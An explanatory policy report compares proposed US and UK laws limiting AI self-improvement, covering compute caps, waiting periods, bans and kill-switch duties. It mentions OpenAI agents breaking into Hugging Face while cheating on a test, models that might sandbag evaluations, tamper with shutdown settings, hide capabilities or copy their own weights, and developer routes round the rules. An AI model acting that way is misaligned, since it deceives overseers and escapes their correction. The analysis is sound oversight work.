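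California's SB 27 restricts particular uses of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) summarize its main terms in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they also list many ways to get around it. The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A "very large frontier developer" is one that has trained at least one such model and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months.

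For a set period after a frontier model's weights last change, such a developer may only train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers, and run it for safety and security. It may not use the model internally to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to "materially improve frontier AI architectures or training processes". A separate cap limits the share of the developer's compute that goes to frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.

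AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on the same day, would require developers to assess self-improvement as a danger. It would amend SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The existing law, as CounselStack reproduces it, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk too. A developer would then have to assess self-improvement even if nobody could yet foresee any deaths or damage.

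AB 1 would require the assessment before internal use as well as before release, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). It also covers more companies than SB 27, because its strongest duties apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on frontier research.

McNerney's SB 11 depends more on the definition of self-improvement than the other California bills do, because its moratorium would halt all work that meets the definition. Under AB 1, a developer unsure whether its work qualified could simply assess the risk.

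Imprecise wording would do the least harm in the federal *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Act would authorise assessments by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and set requirements for the agreements under which developers let federal evaluators test their models. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides describes its subject as how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models". Evaluators could also request estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. If a developer and an evaluator disagreed about what counts, the resulting statistic would be poor, but no research would stop.

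### Banning a result instead of a process

Two other bills define their targets by the end product. Barrett reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, it would curb systems that could seriously damage British security through their capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities".

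That test does not depend on how a system was developed. A specialised hacking system that could disable a government's communications might meet it without being superintelligent. A laboratory could run a fully closed research loop and produce only models that fail to meet it because they are too weak to threaten the authorities. A ban on the process would stop that loop from the start, before anyone knew whether its models would be dangerous, and would also stop some harmless research.

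If a law bans a result, such as AI that could overpower a government, nobody can safely test whether a system has reached it, and by the time the answer is obvious it may be too late to enforce the law. Sobel's bill therefore also seeks to monitor and curtail the precursors of superintelligence. Officials would have to decide whether automated AI research is one of them, which again raises the problem of defining self-improvement. Sobel told Parliament that a superintelligent AI would be "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down".

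A ban could also identify dangerous designs by their properties before anyone builds them. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposed that governments ban the building of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above that of the most capable people. He considers such systems inherently uncontrollable when they are superhuman. Developers could still build very capable AI if they left out one of the three properties. A chess program can beat every human player and be harmless because it does nothing else, and a general assistant is easier to control if a person has to direct each step.

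Aguirre would back this up with hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI. Companies that built systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, meaning liable even if they had not been careless. Builders of more limited systems would have some protection from that liability. But none of the three properties has a natural cut-off. Autonomy is probably the easiest to disguise, since a company can appoint a human supervisor who hardly ever intervenes.

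### Four lines and five cases

A legislature that restricts the process can draw the line in four places:

- **Activity:** nobody may use AI for work that goes into building a more capable AI model.
- **Human approval:** an AI may do such work, or change itself, only if a person approves.
- **Measured capability:** the restrictions apply to any model that can complete an AI research project alone in a test, whatever its developer uses it for.
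- **A proxy:** a developer may spend only a set share of its compute on AI research.

Suppose a frontier developer is working on its next model. The table shows whether each simplified rule would apply to five things its current model might do.

| Case | Activity | Human approval | Measured capability | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes training code, and engineers review it | Yes | No, even if they barely read it | Only if the model scores above the limit | Yes, but it uses little compute |
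| AI generates training data for its successor | Yes | Depends on whether checking a sample is enough | Only if the model scores above the limit | Yes, unless the data comes from serving customers |
| An agent edits its own memory and instructions | No, since it builds no new model | Yes, unless a person approves each edit | Only if the model scores above the limit | Hardly, since it uses almost no compute |
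| Agents run a full training experiment overnight | Yes | Depends on whether approving the plan is enough | Very likely, since the test measures this skill | Yes, and it may use a lot |
| A model changes its own shutdown settings | No, since this is not AI research | Yes, unless a person approves | Only if the model scores above the limit | No, since it uses almost no compute |

The activity line covers the three cases that contribute to a new model, but one of them is reviewed code, the ordinary work that a ban would disrupt most. A legislature can narrow the line by listing activities, though any list leaves gaps. For example, SB 27's waiting period covers output that improves architectures or training processes, but it is unclear whether training data counts as either. A developer could argue that its new model may immediately write millions of worked examples for its successor. The state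 could answer that better data improves the training process.

"Materially" is also open to dispute, because many small improvements might add up to a large one. Lifland and colleagues call the definition good but somewhat vague, and think it might need more detail to be enforceable.

An agent that edits its own memory can get better at its job without changing its weights, but most definitions of building a model don't cover this. SB 27's waiting period runs from the last change to the weights, so memory edits would not restart it. Khanna's clause on objectives might cover them if the agent rewrote the instructions that set its goal. A legislature that adopted Axios' usage and banned models that learn as they go could end up banning a common product feature.

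Drawing the line at human approval does not restrict ordinary programming, but "approval" can mean anything from checking every line to clicking a button. Anthropic's engineers each merge eight times as much code as before. If the hours spent on review stay the same, each line gets an eighth of the time. A law could demand meaningful review, but an inspector would then have to show what a reviewer had understood. People cannot fully review training data because it contains billions of words.

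The overnight experiment raises the question of when approval has to happen. Whitesides's office refers to work completed without human review, while PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a summary of the same bill, has developers estimate "unsupervised usage". An experiment that runs overnight is unsupervised, but it has had human review if an engineer reads the results in the morning. A developer could therefore report a large amount of unsupervised usage and almost no work completed without human review.

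A capability line avoids these arguments, because a signature does not change what a model can do. The Monitoring Act would have federal evaluators test whether a frontier model can conduct AI research on its own. But if such a test triggered a ban, the ban would restrict everything a model did once it scored above the limit, including helping engineers with code that they check carefully. To avoid this, a legislature would have to list the forbidden uses, which means drawing an activity line as well.

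Test scores also depend on how the model is run. A developer could submit one copy of a model for testing with basic tools and then run a thousand copies with better ones, or divide the research among several models that each score below the limit. Models may also distort their own scores. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were cheating to do better on a test, and a model could deliberately do worse if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions.

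A limit on the share of compute used for research requires no judgement about how independently an AI is working, but a developer can comply without doing less research. Suppose a developer uses 60 units of compute on research and 40 on serving customers, and the law caps research at 50 per cent. The developer could comply by cutting research to 40 units, or by keeping all 60 and adding 20 units for customers.

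SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues warn that a developer could choose a method, and assign its chips to research or to customers, to make the research share look small. Companies with a wider mix of chips would have more scope to do this.

Lifland and colleagues object mainly to the threshold of 10^25 operations, because SB 27's cap and waiting period do not cover models below it. Software progress steadily lowers the compute that a given ability requires. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations today could be matched a year later with 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. They think a new model below the threshold can probably already beat the older, larger models that a waiting period of several months would leave available for research.

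Neither a definition based on AI research activity nor a compute limit would cover a model that changes its own shutdown settings, because the change is not AI research and might take only a single command. A capability test would cover it only by accident. A general approval rule would cover it, but would also cover every trivial edit an agent makes to its notes. Naming the tampering separately, as Khanna's summary does, is simpler and does not depend on how the law defines self-improvement.

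### Evasion and measurement

A broad activity line is the hardest of the four to evade, because having an engineer sign off or switching to a smaller model doesn't change the fact that an AI did the work. Lifland and colleagues worry that frontier developers could leave research to start-ups, which could use the developers' newest models without a waiting period, and that the developers would then get the results. But this gap exists because SB 27 applies only to very large developers. An activity rule that applied to everyone would close it, but would also regulate many small companies.

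Such a rule is also the hardest to apply. An inspector would have to know what thousands of agents had been doing and which of their results went into the next model, and most of that information would be in the developer's own records. Compute is much easier to measure because it depends on physical chips. Total compute is the easiest to measure, because separating research from other uses again requires someone to decide what each job was for.

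A limit on compute is the easiest to measure, but other limits would be harder to evade. Lawmakers are worried about how much AI contributes to better AI, and no instrument measures that. Officials can count compute, but it is only one input to research. Developers can learn to do more research with the same amount of compute, and a cap gives them a strong reason to try.

SB 27 tries to combine some benefits of each approach. It uses spending and training compute to decide which companies it covers, an activity clause for the waiting period, and a proxy for the cap. This exempts small companies, but it also means the activity clause doesn't apply to any developer that stays below the threshold. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below 10^25 operations. That would make the bill harder to evade, but it would also restrict research with small models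 that might pose little danger.

A law can also reduce the damage from an imperfect definition by attaching different duties to different degrees of automation. Newsweek reports that a 2026 Microsoft white paper calls for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, including recursive self-improvement, and discusses where its boundaries should lie. A legislature could, for example, impose no duties on reviewed code, require records of overnight experiments and require official permission for a loop that runs without people. A developer whose work was put in the wrong category would then usually face some paperwork instead of losing the whole project.

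Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a post in a policy newsletter, points out that no rules require explanations or tests of AI systems that other AI systems have engineered. It still opposes such standards for now because it doubts that policymakers could design them. That doubt is a good reason to be wary of a ban that rests on one untested phrase. It is a weaker objection to the Monitoring Act, which would give officials figures on unreviewed AI research before they had to decide how much of it to forbid.

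## Bans, computing caps and waiting periods

The proposals to limit self-improvement range from asking developers for figures to permanently banning superintelligence. The stricter the proposal, the more the burden of proof falls on developers rather than officials. Officials acting under a monitoring law have to find a problem and persuade a legislature to act, whereas a ban requires developers to persuade an agency or a legislature before they begin.

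| Proposal | Who it covers | What triggers the duty | Who or what can change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (US) | Developers with federal testing agreements | A federal test or a request for figures | It sets no limit |
| AB 1 (California) | Frontier developers, mainly those spending at least $100 million a year on frontier research | Internal use or release of a model | State emergency orders |
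| SB 27 (California) | Developers spending more than $1 billion a year on frontier research | Cap: in force from 1 April 2027. Wait: any change to a model's weights | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Amodei's waiting period | Frontier developers | A much stronger model | Ends after perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| Human Control Over AI Act (US) | Mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI | Any self-improvement | A new federal agency, once safeguards exist |
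| SB 11 (California) | Developers of self-improving AI | Any self-improvement during the pause | Ends when the pause does |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Developers of superintelligence | Work on superintelligence | Only Congress |
| Sobel's bill (UK) | Developers of AI that could overpower the authorities | Work on such AI or its precursors | Only Parliament |

### Monitoring without limits

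The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let developers automate as much of their research as they liked. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be responsible for monitoring, would test models before deployment, and could ask developers for the methods behind their figures.

Whitesides says the federal government is "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies are automating research. His office cites the Hugging Face break-in, which resulted from an internal test that no federal agency knew about beforehand.

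The bill would work only if companies cooperate. A developer without a federal testing agreement would have nothing to report, and agreements become less attractive as the center asks for more. If "deployment" means public release, the tests would also not cover models kept for internal use only, such as one of the two OpenAI models in the break-in.

People who want firm limits can object that the bill does nothing to slow a developer down, even one whose figures are alarming. Pat Harrigan, Whitesides's co-sponsor, argues that the government has to understand the technology before it "outruns our ability to measure it". Laws that set firmer limits would also need such measurements.

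Disclosure alone may also have some effect. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland, argues that transparency discourages companies from advancing capabilities and makes egregious violations easy to notice. However, the Monitoring Act's figures would go to federal evaluators, so this effect would be weak unless the government published them.

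### Assessment before internal use

AB 1 would require an assessment before a developer uses a model internally, which is when self-improvement can start. If the law required an assessment only before public release, a model might already have spent months working on its successor. Newsweek reports that developers would have to address severe threats as well as assess them.

Mowshowitz describes the bill as SB 53, California's existing law, plus evaluators inside the companies and "actual enforcement". He strongly endorses it and expects legislators to fix its technical problems.

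A duty to assess and address a threat still leaves much to judgement. A company that found a serious risk could stop using the model, or it could add monitoring software and keep using it. State-assigned evaluators would have to decide whether that was enough.

The start of internal use is also hard to define. A large training run takes months and produces many intermediate versions, which engineers can try out on real work. Assessors could not keep up if every version needed its own assessment, but if only the final version needed one, earlier versions could be used for a good deal of research before any assessment.

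Opponents often call rules for frontier developers regulatory capture, meaning that established companies welcome the rules because they keep competitors out. Mowshowitz expects this objection to both AB 1 and SB 27. He replies that the meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories, so the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is a good answer for small start-ups but a weaker one for a company just below a threshold, which would have to pay for assessments and outside evaluators as soon as it crossed that threshold.

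### A cap on research compute

SB 27 would slow self-improvement without stopping it. The bill would cap the share of compute used for frontier research and impose a waiting period for new models, both starting on 1 April 2027, according to Lifland and colleagues. Legislators have not yet set the percentage for the cap or the length of the wait. The San Francisco Focal reports that State Senator Josh Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them.

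If a developer keeps buying chips, a cap on the share of its compute used for research holds research compute below its old level only for a short time. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research when a 40 per cent cap takes effect. Its research compute falls to 40 units. If its total compute triples every year, it can use up to 40 × 3^t units for research after t years. That limit reaches 60 units when 3^t = 1.5, so t = ln 1.5 / ln 3 ≈ 0.37 years, or about 4.4 months.

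The cap still has an effect after that. Without it, the developer would by then have 90 units for research instead of 60. The developer stays 4.4 months behind where it would have been, but the delay doesn't grow. To hold research at 40 units, the state would have to keep lowering the share.

| Months since the cap began | Total compute (units) | Share that keeps research at 40 units |
|---|---|---|
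| 0 | 100 | 40% |
| 3 | 132 | 30% |
| 6 | 173 | 23% |
| 9 | 228 | 18% |
| 12 | 300 | 13% |

Better software would weaken the cap further. If the amount of research possible with each unit of compute also tripled every year, the developer would return to its old level of research after about 2.2 months.

SB 27 deals with this by having California's Office of Emergency Services review and adjust both limits every quarter. In the example, research compute would still grow by almost a third between reviews. That may be acceptable at today's pace of progress, but at the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculated for fully automated research, each quarter would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now.

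A cap on the share of computing used for research also affects companies unequally. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a well-known commentator on AI, supports other provisions of SB 27 but worries about "fractional compute caps". Suppose two developers each use 60 units of computing for research, but one uses another 90 to serve customers and the other only 20. A cap of 40 per cent would not affect the first developer, whose research takes exactly 40 per cent of its 150 units. The second would have to cut its research to about 13 units or find many more customers.

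The cap therefore favours companies with large sales and gives other companies a reason to push AI into more products. An absolute limit, the same for every company, would avoid this, but it would give the state more power, because the state would directly decide how much research each company could do.

A developer might also escape the cap completely by moving enough of its research to smaller models. The cap applies only to developers that meet the $1 billion spending test, and Lifland and colleagues point out that this test counts only research on models above the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations.

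### A minimum share for risk mitigation

From July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could also require developers to use a minimum share of their compute for risk mitigation. The required amount would rise with a developer's compute, without any change to the percentage. If the minimum were 10 per cent, a developer with 100 units would have to use 10 of them for risk mitigation, and 30 once its compute had tripled.

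But compute measures effort rather than results. A company could meet the minimum by running the same tests over and over, or by relabelling research that mainly makes its models more capable.

The AI Futures Project would have the government measure the capability of frontier models on a single index, such as Epoch AI's, and adjust the minimum to match. Ideally, some of the tests would be private so that developers could not tune their models to them. The group also suggests capping the capability of models that companies may use to automate research. The government could raise this cap over time.

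If the tests were accurate, a ceiling of this kind would be closer to a real speed limit than a cap on compute, because developers could not get round it with more efficient software.

### Waiting before a new model does research

SB 27's waiting period would bar a developer from using a new model for frontier research but let it sell the model from the first day, so the wait would cost the developer much less than a ban on the model. A customer could therefore use the new model for AI research before its developer could.

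The bill's exemption for safety work partly addresses the objection that limits on self-improvement would delay safety research. A developer could, for example, have its new model look for ways to supervise stronger models. But if the model found a method that also materially improved training, the developer could not use it in training until the waiting period ended.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei outlined legislation that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and this wait would let his company keep training and selling models.

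Amodei's waiting period would apply to much stronger models, while SB 27's would restart whenever a model's weights changed, which could discourage repairs. If a developer retrained a model to remove a safety flaw, the repaired version would have to wait again, while an unrepaired copy could start research as soon as its original wait ended. Amodei's version avoids this problem, but someone must define "much stronger". A developer could also avoid the wait by improving a model in steps too small to count, and ten successive gains of 7 per cent would nearly double its score.

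As a second illustration of how much a wait could slow the loop, suppose each generation of models takes 4 months to build the next. In two years a developer gets through 24 / 4 = 6 generations. A wait of 2.5 months, the middle of Amodei's range, lengthens each generation to 6.5 months, and the developer gets through 24 / 6.5 ≈ 3.7. The same wait has a larger effect on a faster loop.

| Time to build a generation | Generations in two years without a wait | With a wait of 2.5 months | Reduction |
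|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 4 months | 6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 1 month | 24 | 6.9 | 71% |

The waits alone would allow no more than about 9.6 generations in two years, however quickly the models worked. Lifland and colleagues like SB 27's combination of a cap and a wait because they think the cap slows research immediately and the wait works best later, once AI has completely taken over the research.

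The example exaggerates the effect because it leaves out the work that people and older models would do on the next generation during the wait. If they worked half as fast as the new model, they would do as much during the wait as the new model does in 1.25 months. Each generation would then take 5.25 months, and the developer would complete about 4.6 generations in two years.

A delay can make a model safer only if someone uses the time to examine it. SB 27's waiting period would end after a set time regardless of test results, so its value would depend on other rules, such as the assessments in AB 1.

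Critics say companies could do this testing without being forced to wait, but supporters argue that competition discourages it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke for SB 27 at its launch, said companies mostly skip some basic safety practices because "nobody has the time" and no company will risk falling behind (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). If every large rival also had to wait, a company could test its systems without losing ground to them.

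### Who would adjust the limits

Mowshowitz thinks SB 27 is much more powerful than a computing cap and a waiting period would suggest. He says it could also lead to "full speed limits and even absolute limits on capability advancement", with the government deciding how the limits change over time. According to him, this could seriously slow progress in capabilities, and is meant to.

He now accepts the risk that the state might apply such a law badly or too aggressively, but he expects some "very good objections" to the key provisions.

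One objection is that the bill would rely heavily on the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes and would need staff who could judge whether a laboratory's progress was outpacing its control of its models. The bill does restrict the office's discretion. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office could set limits only after making regulatory findings and reviewing less burdensome options.

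These procedures would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but they would also take time. Writing every figure into a statute would take even longer, because a legislature is slower than an office that can change a percentage every quarter. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, because they act so slowly.

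Lifland and colleagues fear that the bill will do too little and come too late. One of them puts the midpoint of his forecast for a superhuman AI researcher at May 2027, a month after the cap would start, and the others expect it later that year. Even the April start is ambitious, because California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year. To meet it, the bill would probably have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Independent checks of the compute figures would not start until October 2028.

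They think that if the bill did work, it might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so" for safety research and for federal and international agreements.

An opponent worried about China would see the same year as giving away a year's lead. Becker replies that "we will not win the AI race" by building a system that nobody can understand or control. This reply is convincing if such a system is likely to arrive within the next few years. If not, California would have slowed its own companies for little benefit, though the office could relax the limits at its next review.

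Others would rather leave the matter to Congress because AI development is not a local issue. Mowshowitz responds that calling for a federal bill instead is "no longer credible", and Attorney General Rob Bonta says he does not expect one soon. Mowshowitz also reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both California bills, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls them urgent and hopes Google will back them.

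### Licences and a ban until safeguards exist

Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would make self-improving models illegal from the start. Stan reports that the ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would write safety rules, audit frontier models, and license their training and deployment.

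A training licence is the earliest check on a model in any of the bills. An official would have to judge the model before it existed, using the developer's plans and the behaviour of earlier models. Such predictions are unreliable because even developers do not know exactly what a new model will be able to do. But a refusal before training wastes less money than a later one, and it removes any risk of losing control of the model.

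The ban has no end date, and the government controls both conditions for ending it. If the agency never finished its rules, the temporary ban would become permanent without a vote in Congress. An agency friendly to the industry could instead write a few weak rules and approve every application. Congress could reduce both risks by specifying in the law what the safeguards must achieve and setting a deadline for the agency to decide on each application.

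Licensing also tends to favour companies that can afford it. Under Khanna's bill, developers would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, as well as lawyers and staff to deal with the agency. Khanna says he based the bill on talks with AI safety groups, not on requests from AI executives. That is some evidence of his motives, but a rule can protect established companies regardless of who thought of it. The agency's focus on four large developers is a better defence of the bill, provided the agency leaves smaller ones alone.

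The objection about foreign rivals applies more strongly to Khanna's bill than to SB 27, because a ban stops the work instead of slowing it. The bill asks the administration to seek enforceable agreements and to use targeted export controls against China and other adversaries. But neither condition for lifting the ban depends on whether those efforts succeed, so American companies could remain banned from the work while Chinese companies continued it.

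### A temporary moratorium

Jerry McNerney's bill SB 11 would temporarily stop AI self-improvement in California. Mowshowitz calls it "an outright moratorium". The bill is part of a package that would also strengthen human oversight and set safety standards, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The San Francisco Focal reports that another McNerney bill would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously.

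A moratorium is simpler to enforce than SB 27 because any self-improvement during the pause would be a violation. Inspectors would not have to work out what share of its compute a developer used for research, or when a model's weights last changed. However, a moratorium depends heavily on the definition of self-improvement.

Human-led research could continue under a moratorium on self-improvement, so AI development would not stop. How much a company would slow down depends on how much of its research AI already does. By Anthropic's own estimates, a pause would have barely slowed the company in March 2026 but would have slowed it significantly by August. If that trend continues, a moratorium will become more disruptive and harder to pass with each month that legislators wait.

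A pause can end on a fixed date or when stated conditions are met. A fixed date lets companies plan, but the danger may be just as great when the pause ends as when it began. Developers would also keep buying chips during the pause. If the developer in the first example paused automated research for a year while its compute tripled, it could restart with 180 units for research instead of 60. That might cause the kind of sudden acceleration that the pause was supposed to prevent.

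Legislators could avoid such a jump by having a cap or a waiting period take effect when the moratorium ends. They could also make the end depend on a condition, such as developers showing in independent tests that their models stay under control. Whoever had to certify that the condition was met would face heavy pressure from companies with billions of dollars in research plans on hold.

A developer could also avoid a state moratorium that covered only work done in California by moving the work to data centres in another state. A law that applied to every company selling AI in California would be harder to avoid, but it would invite a legal fight over whether one state may regulate research in the others. Bonta argues that California has a particular responsibility to lead because the industry is based there.

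### Permanent bans

The bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, and the new Cabinet-level department that Barrett describes could not lift the ban. The sponsors want to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The Sanders-Casar bill's ban would last the longest of the proposals, but it would not stop the most work. It would allow a fully automated research loop as long as the loop produced weaker models, while Khanna's bill would stop such a loop immediately. The Sanders-Casar bill therefore relies on its separate pause on advanced AI development to catch dangerous work early.

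Critics can object that a permanent ban gives up the benefits of superintelligence, such as faster cures for diseases, even if researchers later learn to control it. Supporters can reply that "permanent" means only that the law has no expiry date. Any future Congress could repeal it, but people who want superintelligence would have to win that vote first.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition that would end once there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, which made it more flexible than a permanent ban. A law with these conditions could end without a new vote, but companies and officials would argue, probably in court, over whether scientists agreed. Under a permanent ban, elected legislators would decide when to lift it, and they might be slow to do so even after the evidence had changed.

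Alex Sobel's bill in the United Kingdom would let officials act earlier, because it also covers the precursors of superintelligence. Its main weakness is its limited reach, since most leading developers other than London-based Google DeepMind are in the United States and China. If Britain alone banned this work, a company could continue it in California, and a superintelligent system built there could threaten Britain just as much.

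## What makes AI hard to shut down, and what the law could require

Caps, waiting periods and bans limit work that a developer has planned. In an emergency the model is already running, and someone has to stop it within hours or minutes. OpenAI could stop its internal model that quickly after the break-in at Hugging Face because nobody outside the company was using it. A model that thousands of businesses use, or that strangers have downloaded, would be much harder to stop.

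### Four ways to stop a model

People use "shutdown" for four different actions.

| Action | What it stops | What survives | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing a process | One training run or one agent's task | The saved state of that run, and every other copy of the model | Yes |
| Withdrawing access | Use by some or all customers | The model itself, which the developer can still use | Yes |
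| Stopping every copy | All use on machines the developer controls | The weights in storage | Yes, by loading the weights again |
| Deleting the weights | Any future use of the deleted files | Copies that other people hold | Only by training the model again |

A model is still running if its developer closes the service to customers but its own engineers keep using it for research. Stopping that internal use matters more than stopping customer use if the concern is self-improvement.

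Deleting the weights is often a poor choice in an emergency, because investigators need them to find out what went wrong. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a company under a federal shutdown order to preserve the weights and the telemetry (automatic records of what the system did).

Deleting a model also leaves intact any copies that other people hold. *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* (Tao, 2025) compares human death to the erasure of all copies of an AI. By that standard, hardly any order could end a widely used model, and the bills aim only to stop it from running.

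### Many copies in many data centres

A popular model can run as thousands of copies in many buildings. Developers rent servers from cloud companies, some of which also sell access to the model through their own platforms, and a large customer may run it on its own machines. The developer can stop all the copies together only if it has built a system that lists them, sends each one a stop command and checks that it has stopped. If the list omits a group of servers, the copies there keep running.

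Nobody can build a shutdown system during an emergency, so laws usually require developers to have one ready beforehand. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put a similar duty on operators of large computing clusters, requiring them to be able to shut down the machines a customer used to train or run a model. This backup would help if the developer's own shutdown system failed or the developer refused to use it.

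Tao also proposes that people work the power switches by hand and never connect them fully to a computer. AI cannot run without chips and electricity, so this would let people keep control of it. The approach is sound for a single building. If a model runs in dozens of shared data centres, cutting the power would also stop every other customer's work, so it could only be a last resort. Tao concedes that such a rule would be extremely hard to enforce because so many people use AI for so many purposes.

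### Published or stolen weights

A developer cannot recall published weights, even if ordered to, because it has no connection to the machines of people who already have the file. Any useful duty therefore has to apply before publication. California's AB 1 would require an assessment before release, which could serve as such a duty if the assessors counted the permanent loss of control as one of the risks.

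SB 1047 limited its shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. This was fair to developers, who cannot switch off other people's computers, but it left out the copies that are hardest to stop. The federal bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so a company that only published weights would have no shutdown duty. When updating the bill's definitions, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider how developers make weights available, and could expand them to cover such companies. Those companies could probably do little about copies already downloaded.

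Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, except that the developer may not notice. The law could require developers to guard the weights. Under the federal bill, a model that obtained its own weights without permission would count as out of control, and the company would have to report this within 15 days, although copying the weights takes far less time.

### Hospitals, grids and banks that depend on the model

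Shutting down an AI model can cause harm when people depend on it. If a hospital uses a model to sort emergency patients, for example, staff need another way to sort them as soon as it stops. Officials who know this may hesitate to order a shutdown, which would make the model hard to shut down even if the switch works. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the same concern for businesses that have built their operations on a model.

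When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to respond in graduated ways, by slowing a model down, switching off one of its capabilities, or suspending it, and to move services that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But the duty to consider these measures is weak, because the final rules could leave all of them out.

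An earlier version helps if the fault is new, but versions trained in similar ways may share the fault. The bill also puts its duties on the AI company, which can keep an old model ready but cannot ensure that nurses remember how to work without one. Separately requiring hospitals, banks and grid operators to rehearse a day without the model would fill this gap, but the federal bill does not require this.

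### Who can give the order

American officials have no clear power to stop a dangerous model, apart from the export law that the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models. Authority can also be unclear inside a company. An engineer who sees something odd at three in the morning may not have permission to switch off a model that earns $500 million a year, or about $57,000 an hour.

The federal bill would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and AB 1 would give it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The federal bill has no rule for cases where California orders a model stopped but a federal agency wants to keep using it.

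A very capable system might also resist being stopped. The federal bill addresses this by treating any interference with a lawful shutdown instruction as an incident that the company must report and that can itself justify an order.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The sponsors' copy of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) says the breach triggered the bill, but the sponsors, Lieu and Moran, already had the text, and the breach gave them an argument for it.

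The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, wants it passed before this Congress ends. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it in January.

The duties apply only to a company that meets two tests. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

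If officials apply the revenue test to each model separately, a model released in March 2027 could not meet the test before 2028, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. A model that the developer keeps for its own research might never meet the test. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, and could use those updates to close these gaps, but Congress would be leaving a central question to an official.

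The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that protects computer networks. Within the same 90 days, the agency would have to write rules that require each company to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output;
- cut off all users;
- suspend a single account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
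- shut the system down.

The bill does not define "shut down", so a company could argue that it does not have to be able to halt a training run. The agency would also publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, but these are not due until 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rules are due.

A more serious weakness is that the bill does not require the company to test the switch. It also excuses a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it, even if the defect meant that the switch did not work.

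An emergency order needs an incident. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of what it can do, intends or has done from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

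The trigger for this power is narrower in one way, and much wider in another, than the description from Lieu's office, a power to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The Secretary must find that an incident "has occurred", so a laboratory's warning that its model could help cause an epidemic would not be enough. But a model that changed one of its safety restrictions without permission could qualify even if nobody came to harm.

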